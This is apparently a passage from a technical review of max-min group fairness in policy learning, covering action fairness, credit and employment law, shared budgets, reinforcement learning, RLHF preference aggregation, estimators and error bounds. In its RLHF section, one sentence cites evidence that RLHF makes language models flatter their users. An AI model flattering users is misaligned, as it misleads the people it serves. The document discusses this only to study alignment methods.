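That is a good objection to stopping at π*, but it doesn't support blindness. A blind bank would give the business owner the loan and leave them with the debt if the business failed. A guarantee would change the outcome of the loan. If that made the treatment effect positive, π* would recommend lending.

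Biased measurement is a stronger reason for caution about using S. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that American police arrest Black people at higher rates than white people for the same minor offences, so arrest records overstate the risk that Black defendants will reoffend. Fitting a separate model to each group can correct for real differences only if the outcome is accurately recorded, because the models also reproduce any bias in the records.

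### Equal treatment as a duty

Some people think a public office owes women and men the same treatment, whatever the results. Showing that another policy would give both groups better average outcomes doesn't refute this view, but it raises the question of whom the duty benefits.

One argument for action fairness is that it benefits individuals. In the employment office, the course sets women with short work histories back 4 months on average, but some of them would probably gain. Under π*, a woman who would gain can't get a place because of how the course affects other women. She could reasonably complain about that even though her group's average is as high as it can be.

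But a blind rule also judges her by other people's results, drawn from a wider group. A rule based on work history does the same to people with short histories. So the complaint has to be that gender in particular should not count against anyone. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues criticise blindness but accept that there may be good reasons to leave race out of medical diagnosis, such as resisting the idea that race is biological destiny. Lipton and colleagues also accept that separate cut-offs can be a form of discrimination.

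A duty of this kind usually reduces utility. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) finds that fairness and utility are almost always in tension in real data, and offers a way to calculate how much of the loss comes from blocking each route by which a sensitive attribute such as gender affects the prediction. This breakdown is useful because someone might accept the loss from ignoring gender itself but not the loss from ignoring everything that gender has influenced.

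### What the law requires

Frauen and colleagues cite American housing and credit law as a reason for requiring action fairness. The law supports blindness much more than independence, and the gap widened in 2025 and 2026.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by characteristics such as race and sex, which is close to requiring blindness. The federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, had also long held that a neutral rule could be illegal because of its unequal effects, a doctrine known as disparate impact. In April 2026 it published a rule that drops this doctrine from 21 July. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), this was the first time in nearly 50 years that the regulator had denied that the Act covers unequal effects. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate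 Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) warns that the courts may disagree.

The same rule also brings credit law closer to blindness by restricting lenders' special programmes for disadvantaged groups. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that for-profit lenders may no longer use certain protected characteristics to define who qualifies.

In employment, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers both unequal treatment and unequal effects. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma for promotion, because the requirement excluded many Black employees and had little to do with the work. Congress wrote this restriction on unequal effects into the statute in 1991 (Scott, 2026). The 1991 law also forbids different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests, so an American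 employer could not simply adopt the separate cut-offs that Lipton and colleagues recommend.

Title VII's rule on unequal effects is weaker than independence, because it lets an employer promote groups at different rates if the requirement that causes the difference is necessary for the job. Federal enforcement of the rule has largely stopped. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that in September 2025 the EEOC told its offices to close all investigations based on unequal effects alone. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on the subject were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The statute has not changed, and the National Law Review notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it.

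A public employment office would also have to comply with the American constitution, under which official use of race or gender is suspect but not always forbidden. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of Wisconsin, which uses separate tools for women and men to predict reoffending because women reoffend less often than men with similar records.

The European Union's equality directives ban direct discrimination, which is less favourable treatment because of a characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. This ban resembles blindness, with exceptions such as positive action for disadvantaged groups. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge women and men different premiums when statistics supported the difference. The directives also ban indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage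 without an objective justification. Like Title VII, they allow unequal rates when there is a good enough reason.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. Amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A new Article 4a lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. For high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the processing must be strictly necessary, other data must be insufficient, and the developer must delete the sensitive data once the bias has been corrected. Article 4a doesn't require either half of action fairness, but it makes both easier to check.

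### Choosing among the policies that remain

Requiring action fairness is a poor way to help the worst-off group if the decision-maker already wants to help that group and has reliable estimates. Combining it with max-min fairness makes sense only if a law or a moral duty requires action fairness. Many policies may still satisfy that requirement, and someone has to choose among them. In the loan example, ordinary policy learning would choose one that leaves women with 0, which max-min fairness avoids.

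The reason for the restriction also determines which policies are allowed. A lender that is blind only because the law demands it has no reason to require independence as well. In the language course example, the max-min policy under full action fairness gives citizens an average of 11.2 months in work and foreigners 9.4. Under blindness alone, the max-min policy sends only people who speak the language poorly to the course, and citizens average 12.1 months and foreigners 9.7.

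## What besides action fairness can make the aim matter?

Frauen and colleagues are right that, for the policies their first lemma covers, max-min fairness adds nothing unless it is combined with action fairness. The lemma assumes that the decision-maker can give each group its own best rule without taking anything from the others, and that a single outcome measures both success and fairness. Few real decision-makers are in that position, even when they are free to use gender and know the treatment effects exactly.

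### A shared budget

Suppose a health service has enough of a treatment for half of a population made up of two equally large groups, A and B. The expected outcome for members of group A is 5 without the treatment and 9 with it. For members of group B, it is 0 without the treatment and 1 with it. The service knows only which group each person belongs to, and may use this to decide whom to treat.

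Let a and b be the shares of each group that the service treats. The supply limits a + b to 1, and the group values are

A: 5 + 4a

B: b

Ordinary policy learning sends every dose to group A, where it does the most good. Group A then has a value of 9 and group B a value of 0, so the policy value is 4.5. Max-min fairness sends every dose to group B, which gives values of 5 for A and 1 for B and a policy value of 3. The two aims lead to opposite policies even without an action fairness requirement. With twice the supply, the service would treat everyone under either aim.

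Requiring action fairness would also make the two aims agree. The service would have to give everyone the same chance of treatment, which can be at most one half. Both groups gain from a higher chance, so both aims choose one half, giving values of 7 and 0.5. In this example, max-min fairness makes a difference only if action fairness is not required, which is the reverse of what Frauen and colleagues claim.

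A tight budget doesn't always separate the two aims. If group A started at 0 and group B at 5, both aims would favour treating group A, which would bring group A to 4 and leave group B at 5. The aims conflict when the people who gain most belong to a group that is already better off. If the starting points are close, max-min fairness may require splitting the supply. For example, if group A started at 5 and group B at 4.5, treating 10 per cent of group A and 90 per cent of group B would give both groups a value of 5.4.

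When the service also knows people's covariates, ordinary policy learning ranks everyone by treatment effect and works down the list until the supply runs out. Max-min fairness may need a different cut-off for each group. In terms of the adversary's weights introduced earlier, it treats people in group s if

(w_s / p_s) τ(x,s) > c

where w_s is the adversary's weight on the group, p_s is the group's share of the population, and c is set so that the supply just runs out. (People exactly at the cut-off may face a lottery.) Ordinary policy learning is the case in which w_s equals p_s, so that the cut-off is the same for everyone.

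Frauen and colleagues note that their framework can handle limited resources through the choice of the policy class Π, but their lemma does not cover a class restricted in this way. They advise using the criterion to distribute a fixed pool of items, but warn that the other groups may have worse outcomes than they could have had. This is a real drawback only when groups compete.

### Simple rules

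Many offices want a rule that their staff can apply by hand, such as admitting everyone whose test score reaches a certain level. A single cut-off like this can set groups against each other even when the action has the same effect on each group. The cut-off is also blind to gender, as action fairness requires, but blindness alone sets groups against each other only if the action helps one group and harms the other at the same covariate values.

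Suppose a course adds 6 months in work for people with low test scores and 2 months for people with high scores, but takes away 4 months from people with middling scores because it keeps them from jobs they would have found. Without the course, everyone can expect 9 months in work. Group A, which makes up 80 per cent of the applicants, is split evenly between low and middling scores, and group B is split evenly between middling and high scores. The course has the same effect in both groups on people with the same level of score.

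| Whom the office admits | Group A's value | Group B's value | Policy value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10 | 8 | 9.6 |
| Middling and high scores | 7 | 8 | 7.2 |
| High scores | 9 | 10 | 9.2 |
| No one | 9 | 9 | 9.0 |
| Low and high scores (not a cut-off rule) | 12 | 10 | 11.6 |

The last policy is best for both groups and doesn't use group membership. If the office insists on a cut-off, ordinary policy learning admits everyone and leaves group B worse off than with no course. If the office also rules out lotteries, max-min fairness admits only people with high scores.

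Even a rule that uses gender may be too simple to serve both groups. Frauen and colleagues point out that Viviano and Bradic's method learns only linear policies, which add up a person's characteristics with fixed weights and compare the total with a cut-off. Including gender changes the cut-off for women, but a long work history still counts in the same direction for everyone. Suppose half of each gender has a long history, and the course helps women with long histories by 2 months and harms those with short ones by 2 months, with the effects reversed for men. A linear rule that favours long histories can add 1 month to the women's average but at best leaves the men's unchanged, for instance by admitting no men. A rule that favours short histories can add 1 month to the men's average but at best leaves the women's unchanged.

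Ordinary policy learning would favour the larger group. If both groups started from the same level, a max-min policy would choose between the two rules at random, with equal probability, and each group would gain half a month on average. Giving work history a separate weight for women would remove the conflict but make the formula slightly longer.

### One action that reaches both groups

Sometimes no rule, however complicated, could treat the groups separately. For example, a scrubber removes at least 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide from a coal-fired power plant's emissions. Wind carries these emissions a long way, so a scrubber on one plant changes the air in many communities, rich and poor. A regulator may be unable to clean the air for poor communities alone, even if it knows exactly which ones they are.

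*Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* analyses this problem with data on 459 American plants and 35,036 ZIP codes. It uses a model of how wind spreads emissions from each plant and the 2005 death rates of about 2.2 million people insured by Medicare, the public programme that mainly covers older Americans. The statistical method assumes that the effects of different scrubbers on a community add up.

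In the study's simulations, 99.6 per cent of scrubbers benefit one group and only 3.9 per cent benefit the other. Scrubbers that raise death rates are not very realistic, but the simulation isolates the conflict between the groups' interests. Maximising overall welfare means installing many scrubbers, which harms the second group. More money would not help, because the regulator cannot install a scrubber for one group only.

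In the real data, about 99 per cent of scrubbers would reduce deaths overall, so most of the conflict comes from the limited budget. Fitting scrubbers at all 459 plants would cost an estimated $49 billion, and a regulator with less than that has to decide whose air to clean first.

From the Pareto-optimal policies within a cost limit, the study picks the one with the smallest difference between the two groups' gains, rather than maximising the lower group's value. A policy is Pareto-optimal if neither group could gain without a loss to the other. With two groups and lotteries allowed, this rule would select the same policy as max-min fairness (with ties broken in favour of the better-off group) if both compared the same quantities. If the two values are equal under the max-min policy, the difference is zero. If they are unequal, no policy can raise the lower one, so any Pareto-optimal policy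 with different values must lower it and raise the higher one, which widens the difference.

But the study compares how much each group gains from scrubbers, not the death rates that result. If poor communities have higher death rates whatever the regulator does, a regulator applying max-min fairness to death rates would choose plants only by how much poor communities benefit. The study's rule would stop favouring poor communities once both groups had gained equally.

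The poorer group was the quarter of ZIP codes with the largest share of Medicare members who also qualified for Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. Under the policies that maximised welfare, this group gained less than the rest. The fair policy narrowed the difference but prevented fewer deaths. It needed a budget of at least 30 per cent of the full cost to give the richer group the same gain that welfare maximisation achieved with 20 per cent.

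The method allows small departures from Pareto-optimality, and according to the study, achieving fairness meant treating less. Max-min fairness gives no reason to withhold a scrubber that the regulator can afford and that helps the worse-off group.

### Decisions over time

Frauen and colleagues consider only one-off decisions and leave treatments over time to future work. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, apply a max-min aim to reinforcement learning, where a policy makes a series of decisions, each affecting the situations that follow. One example is delivering disaster relief to a network of neighbourhoods. A relief team can be in only one place at a time, so the time it spends in one neighbourhood is unavailable to the others, even if the policy takes full account of who lives where.

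Each situation, or state, can belong to several groups at once. Write g(s) = 1 if state s belongs to group g, and 0 otherwise. (Here s is a state, not a value of the sensitive attribute.) An action a in state s earns a reward r(s,a), which counts towards every group that the state belongs to. Over H steps, group g can expect

V^g(π) = E[Σ r(s_t,a_t) g(s_t)]

where the sum runs over the steps t. The aim is to make the lowest of these values as high as possible, and the solution may be a lottery between policies.

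Eaton and colleagues are particularly interested in overlapping groups, such as women, people on low incomes, and women on low incomes. With d such characteristics there are 2^d combinations, too many to check one by one. Overlap alone does not create a conflict between groups. In the one-off setting, a policy that may use all the characteristics can give each person the action that is best for people like them, which gives every group its highest possible average.

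V^g is a total, though, while the group values in policy learning are averages over a group's members. Since rewards are never negative, women on low incomes can't have a higher total than women as a whole. Some narrowly defined group will therefore always have the lowest total, or tie for it. It seems questionable to give a group the size of one small neighbourhood the same claim to disaster relief as a group that makes up half the city.

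The method is a repeated game between a learner and a regulator, who stands in for the adversary. It starts from a floor α that every group's total should reach. The regulator looks for the group furthest below the floor and puts a weight λ_g on it. The learner then solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the adjusted reward

r(s,a) + Σ λ_g [r(s,a)g(s) − α/H]

where the sum runs over groups. After many rounds, the output is a lottery over all the policies that the learner has found. Raising the floor as far as possible gives the max-min solution. The regulator needs only a procedure that finds the worst-served group, not a list of all groups. Eaton and colleagues proved that versions of this method are efficient when there are few states, or when the groups are combinations of a moderate number of characteristics and the learner has a good solver for ordinary problems.

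They tested a simpler version, which is guaranteed to converge only in the limit. At each step, an agent in a network could stay at its current point or follow a link to another. Points with one or two links gave a reward of 0.1 per step, points with three links gave 0.2, and better-connected points gave 0.3. Without a floor on each group's reward, the best policy was to go to a well-connected point and stay there, so the other two groups of points earned almost nothing. With a floor of 0.04 per step, all three groups were above it after a few rounds. Higher floors lowered the total reward and brought the groups closer together until they earned the same. If moving between points took no time, each group would then earn about 0.055 per step, for a total of 0.16, a little over half of what the agent earned by staying put.

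The three groups in this test did not overlap, so it provides little evidence for the method's main claimed advantage. The guarantee also holds only on average over the lottery. A single policy drawn from it might neglect a group completely, which matters for a disaster that happens once. Eaton and colleagues suggest a stricter version that penalises each policy's shortfalls without letting another policy's surplus offset them.

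### One language model for many users

Eaton and colleagues hope to apply their method to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score the answers so that the preferred ones score higher. If two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, the reward model takes the probability that someone prefers the first to be

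exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Further training then makes the language model more likely to give high-reward answers, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

If different groups of people want different answers, pooling their comparisons averages their preferences in proportion to the number of comparisons from each group. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derived a lower bound on how far the resulting model falls short of the best model for a given group. The bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks. They proposed to learn a separate reward model for each group and train the language model to

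maximise, over policies π, the minimum over groups u of F_u(π), less the penalty

where F_u(π) is the average reward of the model's answers according to group u.

The algorithm works without labels for group membership. It assigns each person to the reward model that best explains their choices, refits the reward models, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. At each step of training the language model, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward.

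In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80 per cent of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20 per cent favoured short ones. Ordinary training produced long, positive reviews, while max-min training produced short, positive ones. A review can be both short and positive, so the groups' preferences hardly conflicted.

Chakraborty and colleagues also trained Tulu2-7B, a larger model, on three pairs of groups with different preferences. GPT-4 simulated the users and judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the trained model beat the original, first for the majority group and then for the minority.

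| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, ten majority users to one minority user | 55.1, 45.1 | 54.0, 46.0 | 56.0, 45.0 |
| One reward model, equal numbers | 56.0, 52.0 | 53.7, 54.0 | 55.9, 52.6 |
| Max-min training | 57.5, 60.0 | 54.5, 56.0 | 57.8, 55.6 |

The middle row is the fairer comparison for max-min training, which appears to have used equal numbers from each group. Compared with that row, the minority's gains are between 2 and 8 points, whereas the gains over the top row seem much larger. The test had only 50 prompts, so the standard error of each percentage is about 7 points. Max-min training also did slightly better for the majority in all three pairs, so the experiment did not test how the method handles a trade-off between the groups.

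Comparing groups' rewards is also difficult because the data do not determine the level of each group's rewards, which max-min training requires to identify the worst-off group. The formula for preferences depends only on the difference between r₁ and r₂, so adding 10 to all of one group's rewards leaves its predicted choices unchanged, but could stop that group from ever counting as the worst-off. The employment office example did not have this problem, because a month in work is the same unit for women and men.

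One way round this is to measure how far each group falls short of the best it could have, since any added constant then cancels. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) gives guarantees of this sort. It criticises a related method, Group Robust Preference Optimization, for minimising the largest training loss of any group. A group with a smaller loss may still be far from its own best result, and the method does not address that. However, comparing shortfalls is not max-min fairness, and the North Dakota income example showed that the choice between the two can matter a great deal.

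*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a different way of combining preferences, population-proportional alignment, in which a group's influence reflects its size. Suppose 80 per cent of users want one answer to a question and 20 per cent want another, and each user gets a value of 1 from their preferred answer and 0 from the other.

| Aim | How often the model gives the majority's answer | Majority's value | Minority's value | Average |
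|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Proportional influence | 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Max-min fairness | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under max-min fairness, a minority making up one in a thousand people would still get its preferred answer half the time. That seems excessive for a matter of taste, and it gives people a reason to present themselves as a separate group.

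Standard RLHF isn't in the table because it need not maximise the average. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) compares it with the policy that does, and finds that switching to that policy harms some users and benefits others. A minority's losses under RLHF may therefore come partly from a poor method of averaging rather than from the decision to average. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) traces the neglect of minorities to reward-model learning, though only with controlled data. It recommends keeping different preferences separate at that stage, but building a single model still requires deciding how to combine them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists making this decision explicit as an advantage of max-min training, among other methods.

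Cost is another consideration. *MPO* (2025) reports that max-min training has practical limitations and proposes mixing preferences in a cheaper step after training.

### Adapting the model to each user

In the example with two answers, a model that knew what each user wanted could give everyone a value of 1. The first lemma applies here, with the user's preferences in place of gender, so aiming for max-min fairness makes no difference. Chakraborty and colleagues mention personalised models as a separate line of research, but they aim to train a single model for everyone.

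Group Robust Preference Optimization gives the model a label for the user's group, so its max-min objective would be unnecessary with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. In practice, the groups share one network of limited size, so improving the answers for one group may make them worse for another, much as women and men had to share the weights in a linear rule.

Adapting to people also requires their feedback, which costs money to collect. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies how to spend a fixed budget for preference data. It finds that maximising average utility can leave some groups' requirements unmet even when the budget could cover everyone's. Its alternative has a parameter that sets how strongly to favour badly served groups, and at a sufficiently extreme setting the best allocation is the max-min one. So even if personalisation stops groups from competing over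 the model's answers, they can still compete over whose feedback is collected.

A model cannot serve each user separately if its answers affect other people. For example, one user may want a highly persuasive message that its recipient would be better off not getting. Some texts, such as public notices, also have to serve many readers with a single version.

A deeper objection is that satisfying preferences may be the wrong goal. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations, points to evidence that RLHF makes models flatter their users. It also cites work that would replace preference matching with standards negotiated among everyone affected. If the outcome were user approval, a model that flattered each user in exactly the way they liked would score well with every group, so applying max-min fairness would not reveal the problem.

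### Two outcomes

The ordinary optimum and the max-min policy can also differ when a bank chooses its policy to maximise profit while a regulator judges fairness by what happens to borrowers. Frauen and colleagues allow Y to be transformed but do not provide for separate utility functions.

Suppose the bank is allowed to use gender, has no limit on lending and knows the effects of its loans. Each row below represents a quarter of the applicants.

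| Applicants | Bank's profit from a loan | Borrower's gain from a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Women, low income | −1 | 4 |
| Women, high income | 2 | 2 |
| Men, low income | 3 | −2 |
| Men, high income | 2 | 2 |

The bank makes most of its money on low-income men, perhaps through late fees. To maximise profit, it lends to everyone except low-income women and earns 1.75 per applicant. Women then gain 1 on average and men gain 0. If it lent to everyone except low-income men, women would gain 3 on average and men 1, the highest possible average for each group. The bank would still earn 0.75 per applicant.

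If both groups start from the same level, the profit-maximising policy is not max-min fair for borrowers. The improvement comes from using the borrower's gain as the outcome. Ordinary policy learning with that outcome would also choose the better policy, since the lemma applies once both aims use it. Max-min fairness is a weaker requirement than ordinary policy learning here. Men cannot gain more than 1 on average, so the bank could satisfy max-min fairness by lending only to people with high incomes. Both groups would then gain 1 on average, the bank would earn 1 per applicant, and low-income women would go without loans worth 4 to each of them.

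The groups begin to compete if the bank must also make a certain profit, say 1.5 per applicant. The regulator chooses the policy that is best for borrowers within that limit, and the policy may use gender. Maximising borrowers' average gain means lending to everyone. The harmful loans to low-income men then pay for the unprofitable loans to low-income women, so women gain 3 on average and men gain nothing. The max-min policy is to refuse low-income women and give each low-income man a two in three chance of a loan, which is just enough to reach the required profit. Women's average gain falls to 1 and men's rises to 1/3. The profit requirement works like the shared budget in the health service.

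## How is such a policy learned from data, and how well has it worked?

The examples so far took the treatment effects as known. A real office has only its records, so it must estimate each group's value under every policy it considers, then look for the policy that gives the worst-off group the highest estimated value. Either step can introduce errors, which are usually largest for the group with the fewest records.

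### Three ways to estimate a group's value

Frauen and colleagues describe three estimators. Each assigns a score ψ_i to every person i in the records and estimates the value of group s, V̂_s(π), as the average score of the group's members. Let π_i be the chance that the new policy gives person i the action.

One option is an outcome model, which predicts each person's outcome with the action (μ̂₁) and without it (μ̂₀). The score mixes the two predictions in the policy's proportions:

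ψ_i = π_i μ̂₁(X_i,S_i) + (1 − π_i) μ̂₀(X_i,S_i)

Inverse weighting uses recorded outcomes instead of predictions. It needs the propensity score e_i, the chance that person i had of receiving the action under the old decisions. The score is

ψ_i = r_i Y_i

where r_i is π_i/e_i for people who received the action and (1 − π_i)/(1 − e_i) for people who did not. If the old caseworkers placed one woman in ten and the new policy places all of them, each woman who took the course stands in for ten, and the other women count for nothing.

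The doubly robust estimator starts from the outcome model and uses the weighted records to correct it:

ψ_i = π_i μ̂₁(X_i,S_i) + (1 − π_i) μ̂₀(X_i,S_i) + r_i (Y_i − μ̂_A(X_i,S_i))

where μ̂_A is the prediction for the action that the person actually received.

Suppose the employment office has records of 100 women with short work histories. Ten of them took the course and averaged 5 months in work. The office wants to know how many months these women would average if it placed all 100 on the course, and the right answer is 5 months.

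| Mistake | Outcome model | Inverse weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The model predicts 8 months with the course | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| The office puts the propensity score at 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Both | 8 | 2.5 | 6.5 |

With both mistakes, the doubly robust estimate is off by their product, 3 × (1 − 0.1/0.2) = 1.5 months. The error is zero if either factor is zero, which is why the estimate is called doubly robust.

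Inverse weighting is also noisy. If each of the 100 women had a one in ten chance of taking the course but 12 took it, each of the 12 still counts ten times, and the estimate rises from 5 months to 6 by chance alone. The doubly robust estimate stays at 5 if the outcome model is right. Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025) also prefer the doubly robust estimator in *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, because an outcome model alone can be badly biased when the new policy differs a lot from the old decisions.

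### FairPol

FairPol, the method that Frauen and colleagues propose, deals with action fairness first and max-min fairness afterwards.

In the first step, a neural network turns the covariates X into a new set of numbers, Φ(X), called a representation. The aim is to make Φ(X) independent of S while keeping as much other information about the outcome as possible. Any policy that takes only Φ(X) as input is blind, and its recommendations are independent of S to the extent that Φ(X) is.

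Two more networks guide the training. An outcome network predicts Y from Φ(X), and an attribute network predicts S from Φ(X). The training alternates between two updates:

- It adjusts the representation and the outcome network to reduce the squared error in predicting Y, plus γ times a "confusion loss".
- It adjusts the attribute network to predict S better from the current representation.

For one person, the confusion loss is −(1/m) Σ log q_j, where m is the number of groups and q_j is the probability that the attribute network assigns to group j. This loss is lowest when all groups get equal probability. But if women are a fifth of the population and Φ(X) carries no information about gender, a good attribute network will give everyone a 20 per cent probability of being a woman. The method still works because the loss is convex. Provided the attribute network outputs the true probabilities,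 the average loss is lowest when those probabilities are the same for every person, which happens only if Φ(X) is independent of S.

On simulated data, Frauen and colleagues compared this loss with two other ways of hiding S. One trains the representation to make the attribute network's error as large as possible, and the other penalises differences between the groups' distributions of Φ(X). The confusion loss gave the best trade-off between action fairness and policy value.

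The outcome network is a weak point, because it predicts Y without using data on who received the action. Suppose half the applicants with a driving licence and half of those without one took a course. It added 2 months in work for people with a licence, who would otherwise have averaged 8, and took away 2 months from people without one, who would otherwise have averaged 10. Both groups then have a recorded average of 9 months. A licence therefore doesn't help to predict Y, and training can drop it from Φ(X) without making the predictions worse, even though the office needs it to decide who should take the course.

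In the second step, a policy network takes Φ(X) and outputs a probability of receiving the action. The training adjusts it to

maximise, over policies π based on Φ(X), the minimum over s of V̂_s(π).

Each adjustment raises the estimated value for the group where it is currently lowest. In the student-loan example, this moves the chance that a student with high grades gets a loan towards 1/3, where the two groups' values are equal.

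### Reweighting the group that does worst

*Minimax Group Fairness* pursues a similar aim for prediction models by a different method, a repeated game between a learner and a regulator, much like the one Eaton and colleagues later used for decisions over time. Each group k starts with a weight λ_k equal to its share of the population. In every round, the learner fits the model with the lowest weighted error, and the regulator then multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × the group's error), where η sets the size of the adjustment. Groups with larger errors therefore count for more when the learner fits the next model. The final output is a lottery in which every round's model is equally likely to be chosen.

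The method also works for policies if a group's error is defined as a constant minus its value. In the loan example, let the constant be 1. Women start with a weight of 0.2, and while their weight is below 1/3, the learner lends to everyone with high grades. Women's error is then 1 and men's is 0, so women's weight rises. Once it passes 1/3, the learner lends to nobody. Women's error is then 0 and men's is 0.5, so men's weight rises, but only half as fast. Women's weight therefore stays around 1/3 if the learner lends in one round out of three. The final lottery gives each applicant with high grades a one in three chance of a loan, which is the max-min policy, though no single round's policy comes close to it.

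With K groups and errors between 0 and 1, the lottery's highest group error is within ε of the best possible after ln K/(2ε²) rounds. For ε = 0.01, that is about 3,500 rounds for two groups and 10,400 for eight. The guarantee requires solving the weighted problem exactly in every round. This is possible for linear regression, but yes-or-no classification requires approximate methods. Finding the best yes-or-no policy in a restricted class is hard for the same reason.

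A second version of the algorithm minimises overall error while keeping every group's error below a ceiling. If the ceiling is as low as possible, this selects the minimax model with the lowest overall error, which FairPol's objective does not do. Its guarantee is much weaker, though, requiring 270,400 rounds for two groups and ε = 0.1, compared with 35 for the basic version.

FairPol produces a single policy rather than a lottery over thousands of them. But its training is not guaranteed to find the best policy network, and one of its results suggests that it sometimes fails to.

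### How the error bound depends on the smallest group

Frauen and colleagues do prove a bound on a different error, the amount by which the estimated lowest group value can exceed the true one. With probability at least 1 − p₁ − p₂, every policy in the class satisfies

min V_s(π) ≥ min V̂_s(π) − (2CK/ν) [R + √(8 log(2m/p₁)/n) + ℓ/(ν√n − ℓ)]

where ℓ = 1 − ν + √(log(m/p₂)/2). Here n is the number of records, m is the number of groups, outcomes lie between −C and C, and every group makes up at least a share ν of the population. R measures how well the policy class can fit pure noise. The bound applies only if ν√n is larger than ℓ.

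The smallest group's share appears twice in the bound and has a large effect on it. An example with 3,000 records, two groups, outcomes between −1 and 1, and a probability of 95 per cent shows this for the outcome-model estimator, for which K = 1. Even without R, the bound allows an error of 0.78 if the groups are equally large, and 17.7 if one of them makes up 10 per cent. The second figure guarantees nothing, because no value can be below −1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 37 million records.

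Actual errors are much smaller than that. For one fixed policy, the average score of 300 people, with scores between −1 and 1, has a standard error of at most 0.06. The bound is loose because it has to hold for every policy at once and for the worst possible data. *Minimax Group Fairness* gives a tighter bound for prediction, roughly proportional to 1/√n_k, where n_k is the size of the smallest group's sample. Reducing a group from half of the data to a tenth multiplies this bound by slightly more than 2, compared with 23 in the calculation above.

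The constant K depends on the estimator. If everyone's chance of receiving the action was between 10 and 90 per cent, K is 1 for the outcome model, 5 for inverse weighting and 11 for the doubly robust estimator. The outcome model's smaller K is no reason to prefer it, because the bound treats the outcome averages and propensity scores as known and so ignores the errors that the doubly robust estimator corrects.

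### Why the lowest estimate is too low

Even if each group's estimated value is right on average, the lowest estimate is on average below the true lowest value. It can never be above the estimate for the group that is truly worst off, and it is below that estimate whenever chance makes another group look worse.

Suppose women and men both average 10 months in work under some policy, and each estimate has a standard error of 1 month. With normally distributed errors, the lower of the two estimates would average 9.4 months. With eight such groups, the lowest would average 8.6. But if men averaged 12 months and women 10, the lower estimate would be only 0.05 months too low on average. This bias is largest when the groups' values are equal, and max-min policies often make them equal.

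The search for a policy creates a bias in the other direction. The office picks the policy whose lowest estimate is highest, and that estimate may be high partly by luck. Testing the policy on records that the office set aside before the search removes this second bias but not the first. Reporting every group's value with its standard error is safer than reporting only the minimum.

Small batches can also make training noisy. FairPol's networks train on batches of 32, 64 or 128 records, and a group that makes up a tenth of the population has about three members in a batch of 32. If the program computes the lowest group value separately for each batch, as is common, chance will often determine which group's value each training step is meant to raise.

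### Who bears the estimation error

In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) build on Liang and colleagues' frontier to examine how limited data affect two groups that share one linear prediction model. They consider a designer who chooses how much weight to put on each group's error, and compare the model the designer fits to a sample with the best model for those weights.

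Because the best model minimises the weighted error, a small mistake δ in its coefficients raises the weighted error only in proportion to δ². Each group's own error can change in proportion to δ, which is much larger when δ is small. When one group's error rises in this way, the other's falls by an amount that almost cancels the rise in the weighted total. In large samples, under some simplifying assumptions, each group has a nearly even chance of being the one whose error falls.

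The loan example behaves similarly. With the adversary's weights, the weighted average does not depend on the chance of a loan. If estimation error leads the lender to set this chance at 0.43 instead of 0.33, women's value falls from 0.67 to 0.57 and men's rises to 0.72. The lowest group value therefore falls by 0.1, but a lender who monitored only the weighted average would not notice.

Collecting more data on the right people reduces such errors. If the designer already knows how the covariates are distributed in each of two groups, and they vary equally in both, Fallah and colleagues' rule is to sample each group in proportion to its weight times the standard deviation of its noise. A group with a third of the weight but twice the standard deviation should supply half of the sample. If the designer also has to learn the covariates' distributions from the sample, and the best models for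 the two groups differ greatly, the rule moves towards equal numbers from each. For a max-min policy, the relevant weights would be the adversary's, which depend on the unknown group values, so an office would need a first round of data to estimate them.

Groups with equal sample sizes can still have unequal expected losses. When the covariates' distributions are known, the expected loss differs between the groups only because their covariates vary differently, so the same error in a coefficient increases the loss more in one group. This result is specific to a shared prediction model. In policy learning, V̂_s is an average over group s alone, so a small group's estimate is noisier even if its covariates have the same distribution as everyone else's.

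### The simulated lending test

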